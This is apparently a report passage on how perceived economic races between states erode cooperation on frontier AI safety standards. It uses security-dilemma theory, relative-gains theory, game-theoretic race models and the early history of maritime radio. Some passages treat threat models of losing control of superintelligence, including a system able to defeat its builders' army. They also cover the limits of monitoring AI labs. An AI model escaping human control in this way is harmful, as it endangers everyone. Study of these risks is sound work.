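# How perceived economic races between states erode cooperation on AI safety standards

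## How economic rivalry can become a security problem

A safety standard is a shared rule, binding or voluntary, on how people test, build, monitor or report on a technology to reduce the harm it does. Governments have agreed on such rules for ships' radios, nuclear exports, medicines and banks, often while their own firms were competing for the same customers. Since 2023 they have been trying to agree on rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of these governments also believe that they are in a contest for a lead in AI that one side will win. Such a belief is called a perceived race, and it can shape policy whether or not it is true. It often comes with zero-sum framing, in which every gain for one side is described as an equal loss for the other.

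Commercial rivals can still share safety rules. Carmakers, for example, compete hard but put their cars through the same crash tests. Commercial rivalry probably undermines such rules only if governments start to treat it as a matter of national security. The security dilemma and relative gains are two explanations from international relations of how that could happen.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, leaving both worse off even though neither meant to attack. The political scientist John Herz gave an early statement of it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each worries about attack or domination and gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst,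 and the cycle repeats.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why the problem is severe in some periods and mild in others. One of his examples is commercial at bottom. Britain depended on imports and needed a navy that could keep its sea lanes open in wartime. A navy that strong could also strangle the trade of any other country, and German leaders knew that their colonies and shipping were hostages in every quarrel with Britain. The British, for their part, took the new German fleet for an offensive weapon aimed at them. (On this, Jervis thinks, they were right. What they overlooked was the effect of their own ships.)

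His theory depends mainly on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state that arms gains more security than its neighbour loses. The neighbour can restore its security with a smaller arms purchase, each later response is smaller still, and the race gradually stops. When offence has the advantage, waiting is dangerous and each side has a reason to strike first.

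The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Forts and fixed guns are no use for an invasion, so a state that buys only those shows its neighbours that it is not planning an attack. Rivals can sometimes write the distinction into a treaty. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend itself near home but would have struggled to attack the other across the ocean. Combining the two variables gives the four situations below.

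| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma, but a milder one; Jervis thinks most of history looks like this |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; an attacker's purchases give warning | "Doubly stable" |

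Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter more than the facts, and a false belief about how a contest works can be enough to produce it. Before 1914, European governments thought that attack was easy and that the next war would be short. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns made attack difficult. Jervis argues that the weapons of the day would have put Europe in the safest of the four boxes if its leaders had understood them, but their mistake put it close to the most dangerous one.

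Beliefs can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. If both built, he noted, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He still favoured building, because it would be much worse if only Russia built. Jervis points out that Nicholson left out a fourth possibility, that neither side builds.

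This argument about armies needs some care when applied to industries. The closest equivalent of an offensive advantage is probably a large winner's advantage, meaning how much better off a state is for finishing first rather than second. The equivalent of distinguishing offence from defence is distinguishing commerce from military preparation. Jervis observes that a rival's transport facilities alarm states more when they have no commercial value, because only a military purpose can then explain them. Chip factories and AI models have plenty of commercial value, which should make them less alarming, but they can also serve an army, so their commercial value doesn't rule out a military purpose.

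The security dilemma explains how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war, as Charles Glaser writes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Some rivalries have a different cause. If one side really does seek domination, there is no misunderstanding to clear up, and reassurance can be disastrous. In the 1930s British leaders, thinking of the origins of the First World War, believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judges that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, and that it helped destroy Europe. Governments face the same problem with AI safety rules. A government may refuse a rule because it fears the other side will cheat, or because it plans to race ahead while the other side complies, and the two refusals look much alike from abroad.

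States can also end up in costly competition without any uncertainty about whether the other side wants to expand. In James Fearon's model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arming to deter a rival makes the status quo less valuable to the state that arms, so the rival needs more arms to deter it. Heavy spending on both sides is therefore weak evidence that either has misread the other.

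### Relative gains

A relative gain is what a state gains compared with its rival. A good safety rule should leave everyone better off, but a government may still reject it if its rival would gain more. Kenneth Waltz was a leading figure in the realist school, which treats states as insecure actors in a world without a government. He argued that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" because the one with the larger share might use it to damage the other.

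Joseph Grieco put this into a formula, which he defended in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988):

utility = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

The coefficient *k* measures how much a state minds another state gaining more than it does. Grieco likened it to a term in an older model of arms races that represents one state's fear of another. Suppose a shared testing rule would give country A a gain of 3 units and country B a gain of 5. The gap is 2, so A's utility is 3 − 2*k*. That is 3 if A ignores the gap (*k* = 0) and zero if *k* is 1.5. Above 1.5, A refuses the rule even though it would gain 3 units.

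Country B's utility is 5 + 2*k*, so B never objects. If B gives A one unit, each side gets 4, and with no gap between them A can accept at any value of *k*. Governments do make such payments. Grieco mentions the subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, and Sweden's offer to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, which helped interest Norway in a proposed economic pact.

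The figure of 1.5 depends on the assumption that having no deal is worth exactly zero. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, complained that Grieco had left this point vague. In his example, a state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and *k* = 0.7. The state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, just above zero, so it accepts the deal even though its partner gains more than twice as much. This is hardly the result Grieco intended. Lieshout's larger complaint was that Grieco had ignored the status quo. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance.

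That objection matters for safety. If each country loses one unit without a rule, say through accidents, A accepts as long as 3 − 2*k* is above −1, and the threshold for *k* rises from 1.5 to 2. A government that takes the shared danger seriously can therefore accept a more lopsided deal than one that doubts it.

Scholars disagree mainly about how large *k* is in practice. Grieco thought it was above zero even between allies. He pointed to studies of Europe's attempt at monetary union, which broke down between 1972 and 1976 partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much from it. But Robert Keohane expected worries about a partner's gains to block cooperation only where states sought goods like status, and Charles Lipson only where their relationship concerned security.

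Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each published a model in 1991 in which the importance of relative gains depends on circumstances. In Powell's model, relative gains matter when force is a viable option, because a rival can then turn its larger gain into a threat. When war would be too damaging, the larger gain is harmless and cooperation becomes possible. In Snidal's model, the effect of relative gains shrinks as more states take part. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist case through his assumptions, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to worry about a gap in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

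Steven Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), thinks the distinction between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it explains, since any division of a good is relative, and he refers readers back to Powell. That seems right. A state's sensitivity to relative gains, *k*, is better understood as varying with circumstances than as a fixed trait. A perceived race would raise it. If both governments see the race as a contest between two countries, they are also in the case where Snidal finds that relative gains impede cooperation most.

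### Whether countries compete at all

All of this assumes that one country's economic success can hurt another. Krugman (1994) denied this in *Competitiveness*, at least for living standards. He argued that a country does not go out of business, as a firm that keeps losing does. Countries are also each other's customers and suppliers, whereas Coke and Pepsi are almost pure rivals because Coke sells hardly any of its products to Pepsi's workers.

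Krugman tested the claim that foreign competition was making Americans poorer. If it were, the country would have been selling its exports ever more cheaply, and the purchasing power of its output would have grown more slowly than output itself. From 1959 to 1973, output per worker-hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and purchasing power by 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 percent. Slower productivity growth at home accounted for about 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power. Similar calculations for Europe and Japan gave similar results.

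Krugman's argument drew several replies. The title of the economist Lester Thurow's reply, "Microchips, not potato chips", suggests the objection that it may matter a good deal which things a country makes. The dispute was still going in 2011, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that refusing to believe in the race is a sure sign of losing it (ITIF, 2011). As evidence it offered lost manufacturing jobs and its own ranking, which put the United States last of 40 countries and regions for progress in innovation and competitiveness over a decade. Some country has to come last in any ranking, and while these figures may show an American problem, they don't show that other countries' gains caused it.

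Krugman has the better evidence on living standards for the years he covers, but he also concedes that there is "always a rivalry for status and power", in which countries that grow faster rise in rank. That rivalry is enough to create a security dilemma, because a government can accept every number in his article and still fear what a richer rival might do with its money.

Some writers wanted governments to treat economic rivalry as a security problem. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, wrote that the argument over competitiveness "must become a debate about national security", because a failing technological lead would soon undermine American power. Kober (1995), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that an obsession with economic security risked repeating the unfortunate developments of the late nineteenth century, and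 that pressure on Japan while its economy was weak could breed anti-American feeling. All three writers had in mind an American rivalry with a military ally.

### From an economic lead to a refused rule

Put together, these ideas suggest a path from commercial rivalry to the loss of a safety standard:

1. Officials read an economic or technological lead as power.
2. They therefore read the rival's industrial policy, its subsidies and national plans, as hostile.
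3. They see a proposed safety rule as a handicap on their own firms or, if the rival proposed it, as a trick to slow them down.
4. They hold back information that the rule would need, such as test results and accident reports, because the rival might profit from it.
5. The rival sees the refusal and the silence, takes them as signs of bad intent, and does the same.

The first two steps have some support in the older literature. A French diplomat wrote in 1930 that security included a nation's economic interests and the world's respect as well as its territory. Jervis remarks that security in this sense "almost automatically has a competitive connotation", since several countries cannot all have it at once.

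The last step depends on a failure of empathy that he describes in detail. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, so it takes a foreign objection as a sign that the objector has hostile intentions. When the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that thinks its own AI safety proposal is obviously harmless could easily interpret a rival's doubts the same way. Whether the damage can be undone depends partly on whether each side would cooperate if it trusted the other (a trust dilemma) or would do better by defecting whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma).

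The middle steps are conjecture so far, and the whole chain is a hypothesis to be tested against the historical and AI cases. It could be wrong for several reasons. Firms may defeat a rule because it costs them money, regardless of any foreign rival. The two governments' interests may really conflict, in which case neither has misread the situation. Or the causation may run backwards, with officials who never wanted the rule talking about a race because it is a respectable excuse. The hypothesis would gain support if officials turned against a rule after they came to believe they were in a race, gave the rival as their reason, and continued to accept similar rules where no rival was involved.

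### Three kinds of standard

Some standards are likely to be more exposed to this than others. Compatibility rules make things work together, as a common track gauge does for railways. Once most users have adopted one, anyone who abandons it mainly hurts themselves, so disputes tend to be over whose version is adopted. Even these rules can become a security matter. Russia chose a wider gauge than its neighbours, which complicated supply both for armies invading Russia and for Russian armies attacking across the border.

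Product safety rules limit hazards in finished goods, such as the amount of lead in a toy. They cost manufacturers money, and a government may suspect that a foreign rule is meant to keep out its exports. But an importing country can usually test the goods at the border, so it does not have to trust the exporter's government or see inside the factory.

Rules on testing, reporting and oversight go further, covering what an organisation does before it sells anything and how it deals with accidents afterwards. Most rules that governments have discussed for frontier AI are of this kind. They depend on verification (any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement) and on information that the fourth step in the chain would cut off. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory ran its safety tests may also learn what its systems can do.

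Jervis thought inspection could ease a security dilemma when each side was ready to cooperate if the other did, because inspection calms immediate fears and gives warning of later trouble. He also recommended splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking much. Under a reporting rule, states might exchange accident reports first and allow access to laboratories later.

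## What the belief in a winner does to safety choices

Nicholson came close to writing down a game model in his railway memorandum, but he left out the outcome in which neither side builds. The kind of problem he faced depends on how each country ranked that outcome against building alone. If Britain preferred building alone to having no railway, building was its best choice whatever Russia did. If Russia had the same preference, the two countries faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would build though both would prefer that neither did. But Britain may have wanted a railway only in response to a Russian one. In that case, it would have held back as long as it expected Russia to, and the two countries faced a trust dilemma.

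In a trust dilemma, each side will cooperate if it is sufficiently assured that the other will too. Assurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would defect even if it were certain the other would not, so the payoffs have to change. Several researchers have built models to work out which of the two an AI race resembles, and the answer depends heavily on how much a government thinks the winner gets.

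### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

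A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays much the same role as *k* in Grieco's formula for relative gains. The maximum *µ* represents how much skill matters. When *µ* is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on precautions.

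The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Start with *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The price is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Gain and price balance at

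*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and *µ* = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives full safety. An enmity of 1 gives *s* = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither the technology nor the teams' skill has changed, only how much each minds losing.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to *s* − Δ or below. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which carries a 70 percent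 risk of disaster.

The formulas also cover an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. For *µ* = 2, they give the following risks of disaster.

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

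The rise from left to right surprised the authors. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but such a team seldom wins. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close second, which is common. Private knowledge is sometimes riskier than public knowledge, however. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent with private knowledge and 67 percent with public knowledge. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50 percent.

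Many safety standards require developers to report what their systems can do, which is awkward because information about capability does harm in this model. The model doesn't let teams learn about each other's precautions and respond to them, although a trust dilemma calls for that information. A reporting rule could in principle reveal precautions without revealing much about capability, for example by having an inspector confirm that a laboratory ran its tests without publishing the scores. A government that withholds capability data from a rival may therefore do less damage than one that withholds its safety record. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also get in the way of building trust, so the case for withholding even capability data is not simple.

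### When losing control is worse than losing the race

The 2013 model scores every outcome from 0 to 1, and a rival's victory can score as low as a disaster. Anyone who thinks a disaster could kill everybody, including the winner, will find that odd. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes this assumption. It studies artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing ASI until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The paper tests critics' reply that no state would find it in its own interest to stop.

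Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause here is temporary, a halt for the sake of maximum safety, and one of the two still wins in the end. That makes it closer to a demanding safety standard than to a permanent ban. Four quantities then determine the choice:

- The **capability gap**, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The **winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
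- The **cost of lost control**, *C*, is how bad an uncontrolled ASI would be, in units of a safe win. Both states pay it, whoever built the system, and it can be far above 1.
- **Uncertainty**, *σ*, is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build ASI.

A pausing state that wins does so safely. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, so its safety level is 0.85. Writing *s* for a state's own safety level and *s′* for its rival's, its expected payoff is

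chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

A state improves its odds of winning by racing while its rival pauses, and the gain is larger when *σ* is smaller. If two states are equal and only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time at *σ* = 0.1 and 68 percent at *σ* = 0.2.

Each state has two thresholds for *C*. When *C* is above the lower one, the state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and when *C* is above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Comparing the two states' thresholds gives four possible situations, which the paper calls worlds.

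| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were confident that the other would |
| **Preemption** | Both race | Each fears the other's lead more than it fears a catastrophe |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford to be careful, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

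The Trust world is the trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma falls within Preemption, which the paper predicts mainly when the states are neck and neck. Lowering *W* or raising *σ* lowers every threshold and makes a pause possible under more conditions. For equal states at *W* = 1, doubling *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the lower threshold from about 1.6 to 0.8 and the higher one from 8.9 to 2.2.

In practical terms, that last result means that racing loses its appeal when governments doubt that skipping safety work would bring victory much closer, because *σ* measures how little a head start or a cut corner affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret the result as showing that doubt about whether ASI is possible discourages racing. Their formulas don't quite support this, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds ASI.

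### A worked example

The following numbers are the author's own illustration and use the payoffs just described. If two equal states both pause or both race, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.8.

Suppose first that the rival pauses. A state that also pauses expects

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *W*) = 1 − 0.5*W*

and a state that races expects

0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) + 0.2 × (1 − *W*) = 0.88 − 0.2*W* − 0.12*C*.

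Pausing is at least as good when 0.12 + 0.12*C* ≥ 0.3*W*, which simplifies to **C ≥ 2.5W − 1**.

Suppose now that the rival races. A state that pauses expects

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × [0.85(1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*] = 0.88 − 0.68*W* − 0.12*C*

and a state that races too expects

0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) + 0.5 × [0.85(1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*] = 0.85 − 0.425*W* − 0.15*C*.

This time pausing is at least as good when 0.03 + 0.03*C* ≥ 0.255*W*, or **C ≥ 8.5W − 1**.

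If the winner takes all (*W* = 1), the thresholds are 1.5 and 7.5. If the loser still gains a lot from a rival's safe AI (*W* = 0.4), they are 0 and 2.4. The payoffs below are for a government that thinks losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good (*C* = 1).

| | *W* = 0.4 | *W* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **It races, its rival pauses** | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| **Both race** | 0.53 | 0.28 |
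| **It pauses, its rival races** | 0.49 | 0.08 |

In the left-hand column, the state does best by matching its rival, which makes the game a trust dilemma. In the right-hand column, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Both columns have the same technology, the same 15 percent risk and the same loss from a catastrophe, so belief in a winner-takes-all prize alone turns the first game into the second.

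The belief weakens cooperation well before that point. At *W* = 0.4, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 26 percent chance that its rival will. At *W* = 0.6 the threshold is 61 percent, and at *W* = 0.8 the state must be certain. An inspection scheme that was good enough for two relaxed governments could therefore fail if both became anxious.

Both governments can also end up racing when only one believes in a winner. Suppose *C* is 1 for both, but one government believes *W* is 1 and the other believes it is 0.4. The first races whatever the other does. The second would have matched a pause, but its *C* of 1 is below 2.4, so it isn't worried enough about catastrophe to pause while the other races. It therefore races too, and each government can now cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

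States behave differently when one is ahead. Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time when both make the same choice, *W* is still 1, and racing alone shifts the odds by the same factor as before. The leader will now match a pause at any *C* of 0 or more, and once *C* reaches 2.4 it will pause even if the laggard races. The laggard won't match a pause until *C* reaches 3. Between 2.4 and 3 they are in the Subversion world, where the leader is careful and the laggard is not. A safety rule can fail here even without mistrust, because the laggard has little to lose by breaking it.

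Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar dividing line by a simpler route. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in this report from the research organisation RAND, is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Developing it first is worth *A*, coming second is worth *B*, and if either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. A cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

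(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as a trust dilemma, when the inequality runs the other way. The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the gap between first and second place. In the worked example it is the 0.3*W*.

### Does a bigger prize mean a bigger danger?

The example changes *W* but not *C*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, would object that nobody can consistently change *W* without changing *C*. They accept, for the sake of argument, race supporters' assumptions that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They then ask what else these assumptions imply.

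If ASI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. A state could avoid this only if its rivals hadn't noticed the danger, didn't know how far the project had progressed, or thought they would win themselves. In the first case there is no race to win, and in the last the race is too close to leave time for safety work. Losing control of such a powerful system would also be more serious, because if it could defeat any army, it could defeat the army of the state that built it. Loss of control would be more likely too, since a decisive lead would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever ran the system would also hold the same advantage over their own country's courts and parliament. In the terms of the worked example, a government that raises its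 estimate of *W* should therefore raise its estimate of *C* too.

The rise in *C* wouldn't have to be large. A government that moves from *W* = 0.4 to *W* = 1 stays in a trust dilemma if its *C* goes from 1 to just over 1.5. So the claim that belief in a winner destroys cooperation also depends on officials coming to believe in the prize without coming to believe in the danger to the same extent. That seems psychologically plausible, but it is a claim about people, which the algebra can't establish.

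Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, and they assign payoffs of 10 to each state for mutual restraint, 1 to each for a race, 2 to a lone racer and 0 to a lone cooperator. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it is rational for it to build.

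*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) builds up to the trust dilemma through four payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As supporters of racing see it** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the risks of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting that the winner would dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
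| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change makes a race more dangerous, but a country still does better by racing whatever its rival does. The second change lowers *W*. The paper argues that any single step in capability is unlikely to bring domination, since a rival one step behind may still be able to defend itself. A long lead would also be hard to keep, because spies can steal a finished model and a threatened rival might sabotage or bomb a data centre. According to the paper, racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is still slightly favoured, however, because a country loses nothing by racing against a cautious rival and gains by racing against a reckless one. Only the last row is a trust dilemma, and it depends on benefits of cooperation that the first row left out, such as joint work on safety techniques.

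They argue that no rival is ever certain to race, so they don't say what a country should do if one were. They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. If governments reason this way, believing in a race may cause one.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, presents a model in which the fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides pause, both get zero. If one side builds alone, the result is either a win for that side or doom. A state will therefore keep to a joint pause if the probability of doom is above 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. This threshold is 10 percent at *d* = 9 and 1 percent at *d* = 99, and it doesn't depend on how bad losing would be.

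The difference from Roussel and colleagues comes from what the parties have agreed to. Under a ban that both sides keep, neither can lose the race, so how much they would hate losing doesn't affect whether they keep it. It still affects how much trust they need, because a state that keeps the ban alone may lose badly. Under a safety standard, both sides go on competing, and each still has an even chance of coming second. The more a state dreads coming second, the more tempted it is to cut corners on safety. A belief in a winner may therefore undermine modest safety rules more than a complete halt, although a halt is much more demanding for a government in other ways.

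### Which results survive other assumptions

The payoffs are invented, and nobody knows what *C* is. The 15 percent risk isn't much better supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. Such answers don't distinguish the risk created by racing from the risk that would remain after a pause, which the model sets at zero. In the worked example with *W* = 1, a 15 percent risk means that a state matches a pause if *C* is above 1.5. That threshold rises to 6.5 if the risk of racing is 5 percent and to 36.5 if it is 1 percent, and falls to 0.25 if it is 30 percent. Two governments could therefore agree about the prize and about how bad a catastrophe would be, and still disagree about racing because one of them thinks a catastrophe unlikely.

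In the 2013 model and both later ones, a larger gap between winning and losing makes caution harder to sustain, as long as the contest continues under the agreement. The direction of this effect doesn't depend on the numbers, but the thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates.

The choice between racing and pausing is also too crude, because real governments can trim a testing period or delay a rule by six months. Roussel and colleagues say that their Trust and Subversion worlds appeared only after they replaced a sliding scale of safety with two options and let catastrophe be worse than defeat. The worked example supports the first of these conditions. If its two states can choose any safety level, and *C* = 1, there is one stable level instead of two outcomes. That level is full safety at *W* = 0.4, about 0.72 at *W* = 0.6 and about 0.43 at *W* = 1. So with a sliding scale, the belief in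 a winner does even more harm, but the trust dilemma disappears.

This may favor rules with a clear line between compliance and breach. At *W* = 0.6, states that can reduce safety in small steps end up at 0.72. If any reduction counts as a breach and starts an open race, states again have only two options, and full safety is stable as long as each is at least 61 percent confident that the other will comply. Vague standards would lose that advantage because they let every state comply a bit less each year.

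One-off games leave out reputation and retaliation. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation, because a player who cheats in one round loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. This fails if both know which round is the last, since neither has anything to lose by cheating then, or therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues model an in-between case, in which AGI may arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. Until then, each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose both develop at the slower pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This arrangement can hold if AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any given round and if mutual caution earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The second condition could easily fail, because faster development may also bring in revenue faster.

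How close the finish seems therefore matters separately from the size of the prize. With a 5 percent chance of arrival in each round, a country can expect 19 more rounds of ordinary returns, which it could lose by provoking its rival, but with a 50 percent chance it can expect only one. A government with a modest estimate of *W* may still cut corners because it thinks the race is almost over. Danger that builds up over time could make cooperation more likely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation.

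Repeated play also makes bargains possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which the leader can share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees to avoid the most dangerous work. Grieco's examples of side payments were mostly subsidies, but in this model payments often fail to secure a deal. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard refuses the deal because it foresees this. A single upfront payment also fails because the laggard can take the money and continue the dangerous work. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to honour the agreement. When the stakes are high, this works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring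 on both sides.

The hopeful results are weakest on monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. This is hardest with technology that is used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman apply this argument to AI and think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more optimistic about ASI because a project to build it would need huge, visible data centres and would not yet be integrated into the economy. Most proposed safety standards cover systems that companies already sell, so they fall into the harder category.

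A state is also made up of many actors, and firms do most of the building in AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that a government can direct its country's choice between caution and speed. If it can't, an agreement between two governments doesn't stop their companies from racing, and there are more than two competitors. The 2013 model can represent this because its teams could be companies, and in that model more competitors usually mean more danger. Snidal found that worries about relative gains fade as more states take part, which seems to suggest the opposite, but he was considering how states divide the gains from cooperation. Here, only one competitor can win the prize. Involving more countries may make it easier to agree on a rule, but the rule becomes harder to keep as the number of laboratories grows.

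People in government also have their own aims. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American administration that faces an election every four years and may value short-term success over the country's long-term safety. A minister who doesn't believe in the winner's advantage might still promote it to get a budget passed. The models can show how a sincere belief in a winner would affect a government's choices, but not whether officials hold that belief or only profess it because it is useful.

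## Radio at sea, 1902 to 1914: a safety rule between Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany agreed on a safety rule for ships' radios while they were competing to build battleships. It required radio stations to exchange messages with any ship, whichever company had made the ship's equipment. This compatibility rule was also a safety rule, because a ship can't get help by radio if stations refuse to answer it.

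### A network that answered only its own customers

In the early 1900s the leading radio business was the London company of the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi. *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903) described how it differed from its rivals. Most manufacturers sold equipment at a fixed price. Marconi's company charged a royalty for fourteen years, or a higher price that included it, and ran its own shore stations. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had signal stations in many parts of the world and agreed with the company to use only Marconi equipment and not to communicate with ships that used anything else. A shipowner who wanted to reach the shore therefore had a strong reason to choose Marconi, and every ship that did so made the network more useful to the next customer.

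The Marconi company's defenders had a reasonable case. Stephen Gwynn, an Irish MP, told the House of Commons that the company had raised £750,000 and spent most of it on building an organisation, while its competitors only made apparatus. If the law forced the company to accept everyone's messages, anyone could buy a rival's set and use stations that Marconi had paid for.

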